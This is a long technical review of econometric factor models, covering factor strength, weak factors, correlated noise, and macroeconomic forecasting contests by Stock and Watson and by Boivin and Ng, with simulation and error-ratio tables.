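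Keeping more components does not help much here. With 60 months and 2,000 predictors, the error of principal components is 0.69 with three components and 0.65 with five. The third factor has not dropped in the ranking, since its eigenvalue is still about one and a half times the upper end of the noise range according to the formulas for independent noise. Part of the error comes from the shrinkage that Giglio and colleagues proved for such forecasts. The ratio N/(dT), with d measured relative to the noise variance, is about 0.9, so the forecast should be roughly half the right size. That accounts for about 0.25 of the error, but the error rises by about twice as much, from 0.15 to 0.67, probably because the noise also distorts the estimated factor when it is correlated between months.

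Partial least squares is more sensitive than principal components to the number of components. With 60 months and 200 predictors, its error is 0.17 with two components and 0.70 with five, while the error for principal components is 0.15 with three, four or five.

In a second set of simulations, Giglio and colleagues forecast three targets at once, each depending on a different factor and its own past. With 60 months of data, increasing the number of predictors from 200 to 2,000 raises the error of principal components for the third target from 0.21 to 0.72. For the two targets that depend on strong factors, the error falls slightly, from about 0.15 to just under 0.12. Supervised principal components do better on the third target than they did with a single target, because the other targets help the method find and remove the strong factors. Their error rises only from 0.20 to 0.27.

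### Persistent noise

The factors in Boot and Keijsers's simulations are weak in a different way. Every predictor responds to both factors, but the loadings shrink as the number of predictors, N, grows, so the sum of squared loadings is about N^α. For α = 0.5, that is 10 with 100 predictors and 22 with 500. They simulated 5,000 panels for each design. They gave principal components the advantage of using the true number of factors, and ridge regression that of a penalty chosen after the fact to minimize its error.

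When the noise was independent over time and N equalled T, principal components had the smallest error at every panel size and every α tested (0.5, 0.75 and 1). Their advantage appeared to grow as the loadings weakened. With α = 0.75 and a fixed number of months, the ratio of ridge's error to that of principal components rose as predictors were added. With strong factors the ratio levelled off, as the convergence rates predict.

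Noise with an autocorrelation of 0.7 reversed the ranking in small panels with weak factors, because components made of noise can then rank above a true factor. With as many predictors as months and a noise variance of one, noise eigenvalues extend up to 4 if the noise is independent over time, but up to about 9.3 if it has this autocorrelation. A factor whose squared loadings sum to 10 is well above 4 but close to 9.3. The error of ridge hardly changed.

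Keeping more components recovered much of the loss, unlike in the panels with 2,000 predictors. Ridge still did better in the smallest panels with weak factors. But for α = 0.5, the error of principal components with the best number of components fell faster than ridge's as the panel grew. Boot and Keijsers chose this number in hindsight too, so a forecaster who has to choose it from the data should expect a smaller improvement.

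### How well the formulas work in small samples

These explanations rely on formulas for very large panels. Onatski checked his formulas for factors of bounded strength in panels as small as 40 predictors and 20 months. With one factor, independent noise and values of d from 0.1 to 20, the average largest eigenvalue followed the formula closely, even below the detection threshold of √2. The formula for the spread of the factor estimates was less accurate. It overstated their variation when the factor was weak, and the overstatement grew very large as d approached the threshold.

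He also compared three ways of calculating 95% confidence regions for pairs of loadings. One factor's strength was ten times the threshold and the other's was twice it. The first two predictors had unusually large loadings on both factors. The table shows how often each region contained the estimated loadings in 1,000 panels of 40 predictors and 20 months.

| Pair of loadings | Bounded strength | Fixed N, growing T | Strong factors |
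|---|---|---|---|
| Two large ones, stronger factor | 90% | 63% | 64% |
| Two large ones, weaker factor | 84% | 23% | 47% |
| Two ordinary ones, stronger factor | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| Two ordinary ones, weaker factor | 93% | 98% | 94% |

The choice of formula hardly matters for ordinary loadings. For the predictors that respond most to a factor, the usual formulas can give coverage far from 95%, and the bounded-strength formula comes much closer. The noise was normal and independent across predictors and over time, as Onatski's theorem assumes, so the experiment tests whether 40 predictors are enough for the theorem to be useful, but not whether its assumptions suit economic data.

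### What each design assumes

The next table compares the factor that matters for the forecast in several of these panels. For Onatski, it shows the weaker factor instead. A factor's strength d is the sum of its squared loadings times its variance, divided by the noise variance. The calculation for Boivin and Ng assumes 100 months.

| Panel | N | T | d | N/(dT) | Noise over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
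| Boivin and Ng, 40 pure-noise series added | 80 | 100 | 15 | 0.05 | Independent |
| Boot and Keijsers, α = 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | Autocorrelation 0.7 |
| Giglio and colleagues, small panel | 200 | 60 | 31 | 0.11 | Correlated between months |
| Giglio and colleagues, large panel | 2,000 | 60 | 37 | 0.91 | Correlated between months |
| Onatski, weaker factor | 40 | 20 | 2.8 | 0.71 | Independent |

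Boivin and Ng found useless predictors nearly harmless, while Giglio and colleagues found them very harmful. The results differ mainly because the ratio N/(dT) differs by a factor of almost twenty between the two studies. In Boot and Keijsers's panel the ratio is low, and principal components forecast worse than ridge because the noise is persistent. The simulated factors have no persistence, whereas economic factors usually do, so the simulations do not show how the two methods compare when both the factors and the noise are persistent.

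The experiments also differ in how they set each method's parameters. Boivin and Ng fix the number of components in advance, and Boot and Keijsers choose the ridge penalty in hindsight. Only Giglio and colleagues choose every method's settings from the data, as a forecaster must. In all the forecasting experiments, the target depends on the predictors only through the factors, which favours factor methods.

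None of the experiments shows how strong the factors are in real panels, because the researchers chose the loadings, and the conclusions can change with that choice. If the price series in Boivin and Ng's panel had loadings of 0.2 instead of 0.6, the price factor's d would be about 1 instead of 15. With 100 months, adding the same 40 pure-noise series would then cut the squared correlation between the estimated and true price factor from roughly a third to roughly a sixth.

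## Measurements of factor strength in real data

In a real panel, unlike in a simulation, the loadings are unknown, and a single panel is not enough to determine α. The panel's eigenvalues, the estimated loadings, and the correlation that remains after subtracting the estimated factors still each give some evidence about whether the factors are strong.

### Gaps between eigenvalues

If a large panel has r strong factors, its r-th eigenvalue should be many times as large as the next. Onatski looked for such a gap in 148 of Stock and Watson's monthly US series and found that each of the first 20 sample eigenvalues was less than 1.75 times the next.

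A rough calculation shows how small this ratio is. With 148 series and 480 months, independent noise of variance one would have a largest sample eigenvalue of about 2.4. If the panel has no more than 20 factors, the weakest then has an eigenvalue below 4.3, which is less than 3% of the panel's total variance. Onatski grants that the ratio may grow in proportion to N, as strong-factor theory requires, but he doubts the theory is a useful guide to a panel of 148 series because the ratio would be growing from such a low level.

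### Counting the factors

When there is no visible gap between the eigenvalues, the estimated number of factors depends on the rule for counting them. Ahn and Horenstein (2013) choose the k that maximizes the ratio of the k-th eigenvalue to the next. Onatski (2010) uses the differences between consecutive eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of noise get closer together as a panel grows, so he estimates how large a difference noise can produce and counts every eigenvalue, from the largest down, that comes before the last difference above that threshold.

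Suppose the eigenvalues are 20, 8, 6, 5, 2.2, 2.0, 1.9 and so on. The largest ratio is 20/8, so the ratio rule gives one factor. The last large difference is between 5 and 2.2, so the difference rule gives four.

Bai and Ng's criteria of 2002 weigh fit against the number of factors. A common version chooses the k that minimizes

ln V(k) + k × [(N + T)/(NT)] × ln(min(N, T))

where V(k) is the average squared residual after subtracting k components. With 126 series and 785 months, the penalty is 0.045 per factor, so a component has to explain at least 4.4% of the remaining variance. That corresponds to an eigenvalue about 5.5 times the average remaining variance per series. Independent noise would reach only about 2, but eight series whose noise has pairwise correlations of 0.7 would reach 5.9, and the criterion would count them as a factor.

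Owen and Wang (2016) replace the penalty with a test of prediction. They hide the values of some of the series in some of the months and fit a factor model to the rest of the panel. They estimate the hidden series' loadings from those series' values in the other months, and the factors in the hidden months from the other series. Multiplying the loadings by the factors predicts the hidden values. They repeat this for many hidden blocks and choose the number of factors with the smallest overall error. This number can be lower than the true one, because a factor too weak to estimate well does not improve the predictions.

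Parallel analysis shuffles the months of each series separately, which destroys the correlation between series, and keeps the components of the original panel whose eigenvalues exceed those of the shuffled one. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) applies this method to FRED-MD, along with a rank-based version that is less sensitive to extreme values. *Taxonomy and Estimation of Multiple Breakpoints in High-Dimensional Factor Models* (2025) applies Bai and Ng's criterion to data from the same source, and Lyu and Yuan use an eigenvalue ratio, which they describe as heuristic.

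| Method | Factors found in FRED-MD |
|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue ratio | 1 |
| Parallel analysis, data from the financial crisis on | 6 |
| Parallel analysis on ranks, full sample | 7 |
| Bai and Ng's criterion | 7 |
| McCracken and Ng, who compiled the panel | 8 |

The single factor in the first row may be an artifact, because Lyu and Yuan apparently used raw series, and a shared upward trend in such series can create one dominant component by itself. The other counts are close together, but they also depend on the researcher's choices. When *Nonparametric Identification* allowed up to 20 or 50 factors, Bai and Ng's criteria gave counts that the paper treats as too high. This is probably because each added component leaves less variance to explain, so a minor component can account for a large share of what remains. McCracken and Ng found that their first four factors were stable across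 databases and that the fifth to eighth were less so.

Changes in the loadings can also inflate the factor count. If a panel has two factors and all its loadings change twice, a model with constant loadings needs up to six factors to describe the whole period. *Taxonomy and Estimation* calls these pseudo-factors.

Bai and Ng consider their 2002 criteria useful for counting factors with any α above zero, so a count of seven may include weak ones. Estimating a factor is also not always worthwhile, even when it is present. In monthly stock returns, Onatski found that a third factor improved the estimate of the common component in 1989–2000 but made it worse in 2001–2012.

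### Counting the series that respond

Bailey, Kapetanios and Pesaran, in *Measurement of factor strength* (2021), estimate α itself. They define strength by the number of series with non-zero loadings, and assume that this number is about N^α. For a factor that the researcher can observe, such as the return on the stock market, the method has three steps:

1. Regress each series on the factor and compute the t-statistic of its loading.
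2. Count the series whose t-statistic exceeds a critical value in absolute terms. The critical value rises with N, because more tests produce more false positives.
3. If M of the N series pass, estimate α as ln M / ln N.

At the usual settings, the critical value for 100 series is 2.15. Suppose the factor moves 32 of the 100, which corresponds to α = 0.75, and the record is long enough for all 32 to pass. About 2 of the other 68 will pass by chance, so the estimate is ln 34 / ln 100, or 0.77.

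False positives distort the estimate more when few series respond to the factor. In a panel of 100 pure-noise series, about 3 pass the test by chance, and the estimated strength α is 0.25. With 1,175 series, about 20 pass and the estimate is 0.42. Bailey and colleagues therefore limit their theory to α above 1/2.

The estimate can also be too low for a strong factor. A factor that moves half of the series, however large the panel is, has an α of 1 by definition. Yet the formula gives 0.85 with 100 series, 0.90 with 1,024, and 0.95 only with about a million. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate approaches 1 very slowly for such a factor. *Does Principal Component Analysis Preserve the Sparsity in Sparse Weak Factor Models?* (2023) suggests treating a factor as strong if its estimate is above 0.95 and as weak if it is below 0.90. By that rule, this factor would count as weak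 in any panel of fewer than 1,024 series.

Small loadings cause a different error, which depends on the length of the record. If all 100 series have a correlation of 0.1 with the factor, about 15 of them pass the significance test with 120 months of data and about 91 pass with 1,200 months. The estimated factor strength rises from 0.59 to 0.98, although the factor is the same.

Factor strength is difficult to measure partly because authors define it differently. The condition for principal components uses the sum of squared loadings. *Interactive, Grouped and Non-separable Fixed Effects* (2025) gives a definition by Chudik and colleagues that uses the sum of absolute loadings, while Bailey and colleagues count the non-zero loadings. If ten series in a panel of 100 have loadings of 1 and the rest have loadings of 0, all three measures equal 10, or 100^0.5. But if all 100 series have loadings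 of 0.316, the squares add up to 10, the absolute values to 31.6 and the count to 100, giving exponents of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Bailey and colleagues prefer to count because they argue that loadings that shrink as a panel grows make little empirical sense. But when a forecaster uses principal components, the sum of squares determines the error.

### When the factor is unobserved

Macroeconomic factors are not observable, so Bailey and colleagues use the average of all the series as a stand-in for the factor. This works best for the strongest factor. Estimated factors are mixtures of the true ones, and any mixture that includes the strongest factor has loadings on every series that factor affects. The sum of squared loadings for each estimated factor can therefore grow as fast as the strongest factor's.

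Even the strongest factor's α can be overestimated if another factor is equally strong. In simulations with 100 series, 200 months and two factors with α = 0.95, the average estimate was 0.99 because the method counted the roughly 96 series that responded to at least one factor, while each factor alone moved only 79.

To measure a second factor, Bailey and colleagues subtract a weighted average from every series and repeat the procedure on the residuals. They call the results encouraging, but the estimates are poor for small panels. With 100 series, a first factor with α = 1 and a second with α = 0.75, the average estimate for the second was 0.91 with 60 months of data and 1.00 with 1,000 months. The longer record made the estimate worse, probably because the weighted average contains some of both factors. Subtracting it leaves a small mixture of the two in nearly every series, and a long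 record makes even a small loading significant.

### Estimates for economic series and stock returns

Bailey and colleagues applied the method to 187 quarterly US macroeconomic series. *Identifying and exploiting alpha in linear asset pricing models* has the newest estimates for stock returns among these works, covering 1,175 securities over 240 months ending in 2021. Its factors are the market return and the standard size and value factors, which are the differences in return between small and large companies and between companies with cheap and expensive shares relative to their book value. The last column converts each estimate back into the share of series with significant loadings.

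| Panel | Factor | Estimated α | Share of series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 macroeconomic series, 1988–2007 | Strongest | 0.964 | 83% |
| 187 macroeconomic series, 1988–2019 | Strongest | 0.930 | 69% |
| 1,175 securities, to 2021 | Market | 0.994 | 96% |
| 1,175 securities, to 2021 | Size | 0.902 | 50% |
| 1,175 securities, to 2021 | Value | 0.837 | 32% |

The market is clearly a strong factor. Bailey and colleagues measured factor strength, α, for companies in the S&P 500 index, using ten-year windows between 1989 and 2017. The market's α averaged about 0.99 and never fell below 0.958, while none of 145 other proposed factors averaged above 0.90 over the full period.

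They also conclude that macroeconomic shocks are not nearly as pervasive as the literature assumes, because the 90% confidence band for α in 1988–2019 is 0.928 to 0.933. This result does not rule out a strong factor in the usual sense. A factor that moves 69% of the series, and would move 69% of any larger panel, has α = 1 but would produce the same estimate. The band reflects sampling error under their assumption that the number of responding series is N^α, and does not test that assumption. The result is evidence against the simpler idea that every series responds.

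### Correlation left in the noise

Strong factors are of limited use if the noise is also widely correlated. Boivin and Ng subtracted estimated factors from 147 US series. For 115 of them, the residual had a correlation above 0.5 with the residual of at least one other series. Two broad stock price indexes were almost duplicates, with a residual correlation of 0.99. The output of consumer goods and the output of durable consumer goods, a subset, had a residual correlation of 0.66.

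These are the largest correlations for each series, so they are a poor guide to the typical pair. Boivin and Ng also summed the absolute residual correlations of each series with all the others. The sum averaged 14.6, or about 0.1 per pair. Independent series without persistence would average about 0.044 by chance in a sample of 324 months, the length of theirs. Some of the excess could come from persistence, which makes chance correlations larger. The 0.1 average also cannot be used in the formula for the effective number of predictors, which needs signed correlations because positive and negative ones offset each other in an average.

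*Approximate Quantile Factor Models* (2026) also finds more correlation than chance would produce. It estimates factors for particular quantiles of each series, such as the median or the lower tail, instead of the mean. In 121 FRED-MD series from 1960 to 2019, between 21% and 29% of pairs remained significantly correlated after the estimation, compared with the 5% expected under independence. In a quarterly panel of 209 series, the range was 7% to 15%.

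The series also differ greatly in how much the factors explain. In Boivin and Ng's panel, six factors explained 80% of the variance in a survey index of manufacturing employment but only 8% of the variance in utility output. Many price series depended mainly on the third to sixth factors, so a forecaster who kept three components would have treated much of their shared movement as noise.

### Factors that touch one region or sector

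The same co-movement can be described as correlated noise or as a weak factor. For example, a strike in the car industry moves car makers' output, employment and orders together but does not affect most other series. In *A Generalized Factor Model with Local Factors*, Freyaldenhoven treats such a shock as a local factor, without assuming that the researcher knows which series it affects.

Freyaldenhoven proves that the eigenvalue of a factor with strength α grows like N^α, where N is the number of series. With 100 series and proportionality constants of one, factors with strengths of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 have eigenvalues of roughly 100, 32, 10 and 3, before adding noise. The eigenvalues of local factors therefore fall within the gap that strong-factor theory predicts, and Freyaldenhoven found no clear gap between the eigenvalues of 94 US macroeconomic series. For stock returns, he cites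 Trzcinka's 1986 finding that the first eigenvalue dominated but the first six grew at different rates.

A local factor can have the same eigenvalue as a factor with small loadings on every series, so Freyaldenhoven also uses the eigenvectors to check whether a component's weight is concentrated in a few series. He reports strong evidence of local factors in the macroeconomic panel.

The researcher still has to decide which factors to model. Freyaldenhoven lets the user set a minimum strength and treats weaker factors as noise. For economy-wide totals, he derives a natural cutoff of 1/2. In an economy of 10,000 equally large companies, independent shocks of size one leave an error of 0.01 in average growth. A shared shock of size one to a sector of 100 companies also changes the average by 0.01, and a shock to a larger sector changes it more. A forecaster predicting that sector's output would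 want to include its factor however weak it is.

### Strength depends on the choice of series

Giglio and colleagues argue that strength is a property of the panel, not of the factor. Their example is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well. A momentum factor is strong in a panel of portfolios that group shares by past returns. It may be weak in portfolios that group shares by company size, because each portfolio mixes past winners and losers, which diversifies the exposure away.

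The measured exponent depends on which portfolios are included. If all of 20 momentum portfolios respond to the factor, the counting formula gives an exponent of 1. Adding 380 portfolios that do not respond lowers it to ln 20 / ln 400, or 0.5, even though the factor's effect on the original 20 is unchanged.

The estimated strength of the size factor may depend on which companies are in the panel. In the S&P 500, which contains only large companies, it stayed below 0.90 in every ten-year window. In the panel of 1,175 securities it was 0.902. The periods and the number of securities also differ, so the panel's composition may not fully explain the difference.

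A large and varied panel can still contain weak factors. Giglio and colleagues examined 950 US stock portfolios covering a wide range of company characteristics and industries, using data from 1976 to 2020. In a plot of the eigenvalues, they saw at least three strong factors, while the fourth to eleventh were weaker but possibly relevant. Because they could not determine the number of factors from the plot, they reported results for 3, 5, 7 and 11.

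Strength also changes over time. Bailey and colleagues found that the average strength of many of the 145 stock-market factors rose from about 0.80 in the 1990s to about 0.91 in 1999–2009, and then fell back. Their windows contained 442 companies on average, and at that size the rise takes the share of companies responding to a factor from about 30% to 58%. A forecaster who measures strength over a period that includes a crisis may therefore overestimate it for calmer times.

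### One panel and many growth rates

Better estimators cannot recover α from a single panel without further assumptions. Let the sum of squared loadings be S = C × N^α, where C is an unknown constant. *Factor Strength Estimation in Vector and Matrix Time Series Factor Models* (2024) shows that the data identify only the "realized" strength,

ln S / ln N = α + ln C / ln N

If S is 30 in a panel of 127 series, the realized strength is 0.70. That value is compatible with α = 1 and C = 0.24, or with α = 0.5 and C = 2.7. If the panel doubles, S becomes 60 in the first case and 42 in the second.

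Barigozzi and Hallin (2024) argue in *The Dynamic, the Static, and the Weak* that a factor strength α between 0 and 1 makes sense only for panels in which the order of the series matters, and that the order is usually arbitrary. If the order carries no information, they reason, a series added later is as likely to respond to a factor as one added earlier, so the factor's eigenvalue must grow in proportion to N, the number of series. They also put 126 FRED-MD series in 100 random orders and found that the eigenvalues grew roughly linearly as they added series.

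The random reordering is weak evidence because it would give nearly the same result for any factor. A random half of a panel contains, on average, half of the panel's sum of squared loadings. If only ten of 100 series respond to a factor, a random 50 will include about five of them, so the sum will appear to grow linearly up to N = 100, even though it may stop growing when more series are added.

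The argument is sound if a researcher draws series at random from a fixed population, but forecasters seldom build panels that way. Boivin and Ng describe a researcher who starts with the most informative series in each category and then adds the lower-ranked ones. Because the added series are less informative, the factor strength measured in the original panel will overstate what they contribute.

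## Forecasting contests on macroeconomic data

Forecasting contests compare panels and methods by their past forecast errors, which researchers can measure even though they cannot observe the true factors in a real panel. The comparison therefore does not require them to determine how strong the factors are.

### How a contest works

The researcher picks a past start date, such as January 1970, and forecasts each month from then on using only the data up to that month. The researcher then divides the mean squared error of these forecasts by that of a simple benchmark over the same dates.

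The usual benchmark is an autoregression, which forecasts the target from its own recent values. A ratio of 0.63 between a method's mean squared error and the benchmark's means that the method's was 37% smaller. For twelve-month growth in US industrial production, an autoregression had a root mean squared error of 4.9 percentage points between 1970 and 1998. A ratio of 0.63 corresponds to a root mean squared error of 3.9 points.

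Most contests, including Stock and Watson's, use revised data. It is hard to say which methods this favours. Revisions can bring in information that was not available at the time of the forecast, but a factor model might cope well with first estimates, because errors in separate series partly average out.

A contest also contains less evidence than one might expect from its number of forecasts. Making a twelve-month forecast every month from January 1970 to December 1997 produces 336 forecasts, but they cover only 28 separate years, with five recessions. If errors are four times as large in a tenth of the months as in the rest, those months account for 64% of the total squared error, and the ranking of methods may depend on two or three episodes.

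Researchers have also tried many methods on much the same US series. Suppose ten methods are exactly as accurate as the benchmark, and each measured error ratio has an independent standard error of 0.10. The best of the ten will have a ratio of about 0.85 on average. Methods that share a panel make similar errors, so the improvement due to chance is smaller in practice, but a 5% win after many attempts is still weak evidence that a method is better than the benchmark.

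### Eight US series from 1970 to 1998

In *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, Stock and Watson forecast four measures of real activity and four price indexes from a panel of 215 monthly series. For comparison, they forecast each target from a short list of leading indicators, such as building permits and interest rate spreads.

The table gives ratios to the autoregression at the twelve-month horizon. All the factor forecasts can also use past values of the target. In the third column of figures, an information criterion selected between one and twelve factors at each date.

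| Target | Leading indicators | One factor | Number chosen at each date | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.86 | 1.06 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Personal income | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Employment | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Consumer prices | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Consumption deflator | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
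| Consumer prices without food and energy | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Producer prices | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

In forecasts of real activity, the first factor doesn't help, and the second accounts for nearly all the gain in accuracy. The first factor mostly tracks output and employment, which the target's own past values already reflect. The second tracks interest rate spreads, unemployment rates and capacity utilization. It explains 8.5% of the panel's variance, compared with 13.7% for the first, so the share of variance a factor explains is a poor guide to how well it forecasts real activity.

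The pattern is the opposite for prices, where only the real-activity factor is needed. In related work from 1999, Stock and Watson computed a single factor from real-activity series alone. This smaller panel forecast inflation better than the larger one, with squared errors about 10% below the best in this contest.

However, factor forecasts of prices need past inflation. Without it, the forecasts chosen by the criterion had ratios of 1.30 to 2.40. The target is average inflation over the next year minus inflation in the current month. Monthly inflation is erratic, and an unusually high month is often followed by a lower one. Past values of the series capture this reversal, but factors estimated from 215 series average it away as noise.

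The gains are large but imprecisely estimated. The ratio of 0.63 for industrial production has a standard error of 0.25, and most of the other two-factor ratios are also less than two standard errors below one. Stock and Watson also ran a more precise test, regressing the outcomes on the factor forecast and the autoregressive forecast together, with weights that add up to one. For industrial production, the two-factor forecast received a weight of 0.76 with a standard error of 0.14, so it contained information that the autoregression lacked.

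Both the leading-indicator benchmark and the factor forecasts benefit from hindsight. Stock and Watson point out that they had picked the leading indicators partly for their performance in the same decades, which makes that benchmark look better than it should. A forecaster in 1970 also would not have known to keep two factors for output and one for prices. The column in which the criterion chose the number of factors is closer to what a forecaster could have achieved, and there the factor forecast of employment hardly improved on the autoregression and did worse than the leading indicators.

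### From 149 series to 215

Of the 215 series, 149 cover the whole period. The other 66 have gaps or start late, and Stock and Watson filled in the missing values by alternating between estimating the factors and predicting the missing values from those factors. They ran the contest with the 149 complete series and again with all 215, which directly tests the effect of adding predictors. Each entry in the table averages the ratios for the four real targets or the four price targets, with the number of factors chosen by the criterion.

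| Targets | Months ahead | 149 series | 215 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Real activity | 12 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Real activity | 24 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Prices | 6 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Prices | 12 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Prices | 24 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The 66 extra series made almost no difference except for prices at six months. They made more difference when the forecasts could also use past values of the factors. The larger panel then lowered the average for real activity at twelve months from 0.73 to 0.68, but raised the average for prices at 24 months from 0.72 to 0.81.

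Strong-factor theory predicts a negligible gain from increasing the number of predictors from 149 to 215. With independent noise and all constants equal to one, the mean squared forecast error falls by about 0.2% of the shock's variance, which is too small to detect in a contest with 28 separate years. The result therefore fits the theory, but it would also fit a panel in which correlated noise had already stopped the improvement.

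Stock and Watson also doubled the panel of 149 series by adding last month's value of each. At the twelve-month horizon, the average ratio rose from 0.77 to 0.80 for real activity and stayed at 0.82 for prices. The lagged values contain no new measurements of the current month, so there was little reason to expect an improvement, although they could have helped capture factors that affect the series with a delay.

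They ended by asking how much a forecaster would gain from 500 series, or lose by keeping only 100.

### Dropping series with correlated noise

Boivin and Ng addressed the second half of that question. They used 147 of the monthly series to forecast the same eight targets twelve months ahead, with outcomes up to December 1998. Their benchmark was an autoregression with four past values of the target, and they included the same four values in every factor forecast. They used an information criterion to choose the number of factors, up to a maximum of six.

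Their first set of rules deals with correlated noise. They extracted six factors, computed each series' residual (the part the factors don't explain), and found the other series whose residual was most correlated with it. Dropping these closest partners, but keeping the better-explained series of a mutual pair, left 71 series, and dropping the second-closest partners as well left 33.

Two milder rules keep all 147 series but weight them unequally. One weights each series by the inverse of its noise variance, and the other by the inverse of the average absolute covariance between its noise and that of all the series.

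The remaining rules divide the panel by subject. Sixty series are "real" (mostly output, employment, sales and consumption), 46 are "nominal" (prices, money, interest rates and exchange rates) and 41 are "volatile" (housing, inventories, orders and share prices). The table gives the average ratio for the four real targets and for the four price targets, calculated from the figures in the published article.

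| Series used for the factors | Number | Real targets | Price targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 147 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Closest partners dropped | 71 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Two closest partners dropped | 33 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| The same, using past data only | 33 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| All, weighted by noise variance | 147 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| All, weighted by noise covariance | 147 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Real | 60 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
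| Nominal | 46 | 0.63 | 1.05 |
| Volatile | 41 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| One factor from each group | 147 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The 33 screened series forecast real activity slightly better than all 147, and prices equally well. This is the article's best-known result, but it is fragile. The screen used residual correlations from the whole period, including years after the forecast date. When Boivin and Ng updated the screen with past data only, the ratio for real targets was 0.75, about the same as with all the series, and the ratio for prices was worse.

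The result also depends on the number of factors in the first step. With three factors instead of six, the 33 series that passed the full-period screen gave a ratio of 0.94 for real targets. Extracting too few factors leaves shared signal in the residuals, so the screen can drop useful series as redundant. Dropping only the closest partners removed the most obvious duplicates but made forecasts of real activity worse in both versions.

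Read cautiously, the contest results suggest that a forecaster could discard more than a hundred series with little loss of accuracy, as the formula for the effective number of predictors would imply for a panel with many overlapping series. The contest provides much weaker evidence that discarding them improves forecasts.

Weighting by noise covariance is the more dependable of the milder rules. Boivin and Ng repeated the contest with each of the 147 series as the target, and this rule beat the unweighted factors for about 65% of the series. The unweighted factors were the best method for only about 10% of the series, though no single rule won consistently. The results are far from independent because many of the targets move together.

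### Why nominal series forecast real activity

The largest effect in the table comes from whether the factors are drawn from real or nominal series. Factors from 46 nominal series had a ratio of 0.63 for real targets and 1.05 for prices, while factors from 60 real series had a ratio of 1.00 for real targets and 0.84 for prices.

The four past values of the target explain part of this reversal. An equation for employment that already includes past employment gains little from a factor based on other measures of output and employment. Interest rates and spreads add information that recent growth does not contain. For prices, past inflation already contains most of what other price series could add, so the useful additional information comes from real activity.

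This explains which factors are useful, but not why 46 nominal series did better than the panel of 147 that contains them. Boivin and Ng attribute the difference to oversampling. The full panel contains more information about real factors, so the nominal factors rank lower and the forecaster measures them less well or leaves them out. The improvement was largest for employment, where the ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.65, and personal income, where it fell from 0.91 to 0.75. The ratios for industrial production and sales fell by only about 0.04 each.

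If oversampling is the cause, keeping enough components from the full panel should recover most of the gain. Stock and Watson's results suggest that it does. Forecasts of real targets from their 215 series had an average ratio of 0.68 with two factors at every date and 0.66 with four. When the criterion chose the number of factors, the average was 0.76, the same as in Boivin and Ng's full panel. A forecaster may therefore lose more by choosing the number of factors badly than by including too many series. The comparison is imperfect because the panels and the treatment of past values differ, and Boivin and Ng report that their criterion usually chose two factors anyway.

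Hounyo and Li offer a related explanation based on factor strength. The spread between long and short interest rates and the spreads on corporate bonds move only a few series in a typical panel, yet they are among the most reliable predictors of output and recessions. The target therefore depends on a factor with a small sum of squared loadings. Using a panel of nominal series raises that factor's share of the total variance without changing its loadings.

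The nominal panel also benefited from selection after the results were known. Boivin and Ng tried four ways of using the groups, and the best one for real targets was the worst for prices. A forecaster who had to choose one method for all eight targets would have done about as well with the full panel (0.76 and 0.81) as with one factor from each group (0.68 and 0.85).

### Smaller gains after 1985

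The data in these contests include the recessions and high inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s. Stock and Watson's *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors* (2012) covers later, calmer years. It forecasts 143 quarterly US series from 1985 to 2008, using the latest 100 quarters for each forecast. It extracts components from only 109 of the series because the other 34 are totals of series already in the panel.

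Their factor forecast always uses the first five components. They compared it with methods that can use up to 50 and shrink each component's coefficient according to its t-statistic. These included a pretest, which drops components whose t-statistics fall below a cutoff, and bagging, which smooths that cutoff by averaging over resampled data. Bayesian model averaging was the most accurate overall. It weights regressions on different sets of components by how probable each regression is given the data.

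The table shows the medians for selected types of target, converted to ratios of squared errors. In the first two columns of figures, a value below one means that the five-factor forecasts beat those from an autoregression. In the last two, a value above one means that the five-factor forecasts beat those from Bayesian model averaging.

| Type of target | Five factors / autoregression, 1 quarter | The same, 4 quarters | Bayesian averaging / five factors, 1 quarter | The same, 4 quarters |
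|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP components | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Industrial production | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Employment | 0.96 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Unemployment rates | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Housing | 1.06 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Inventories and orders | 0.96 | 1.15 | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Prices | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Interest rates | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Exchange rates | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
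| Stock prices | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| All 143 series | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Five-factor forecasts of unemployment were still much more accurate than those from an autoregression. For output and employment, the gain was about 5% at one quarter, but the autoregression was better at four quarters. In the earlier contest, however, factor forecasts of real activity had gained more at longer horizons. Five-factor forecasts were better than the autoregression for 85 of the 143 series at one quarter, but for only 53 at four quarters.

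Macroeconomic fluctuations were smaller after 1985, and several studies found that they were also harder to predict. Stock and Watson checked this by cross-validation over 1960–2008, predicting each quarter from data before and after it. The five factors beat the autoregression for more than 75% of the series at a one-quarter horizon. These are not true forecasts because they use later data, but the result supports the view that factor models helped most in the more turbulent decades before 1985.

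The error formula for strong factors helps explain ratios slightly above one. Estimating five coefficients from 100 quarters adds error variance equal to about 5% of the shock's variance. If the factors explain less than about 5% of the variance that the autoregression leaves unexplained, including them makes the forecast worse, even when the factors are estimated perfectly. More predictors would not help, because the added error depends on T and not on N.

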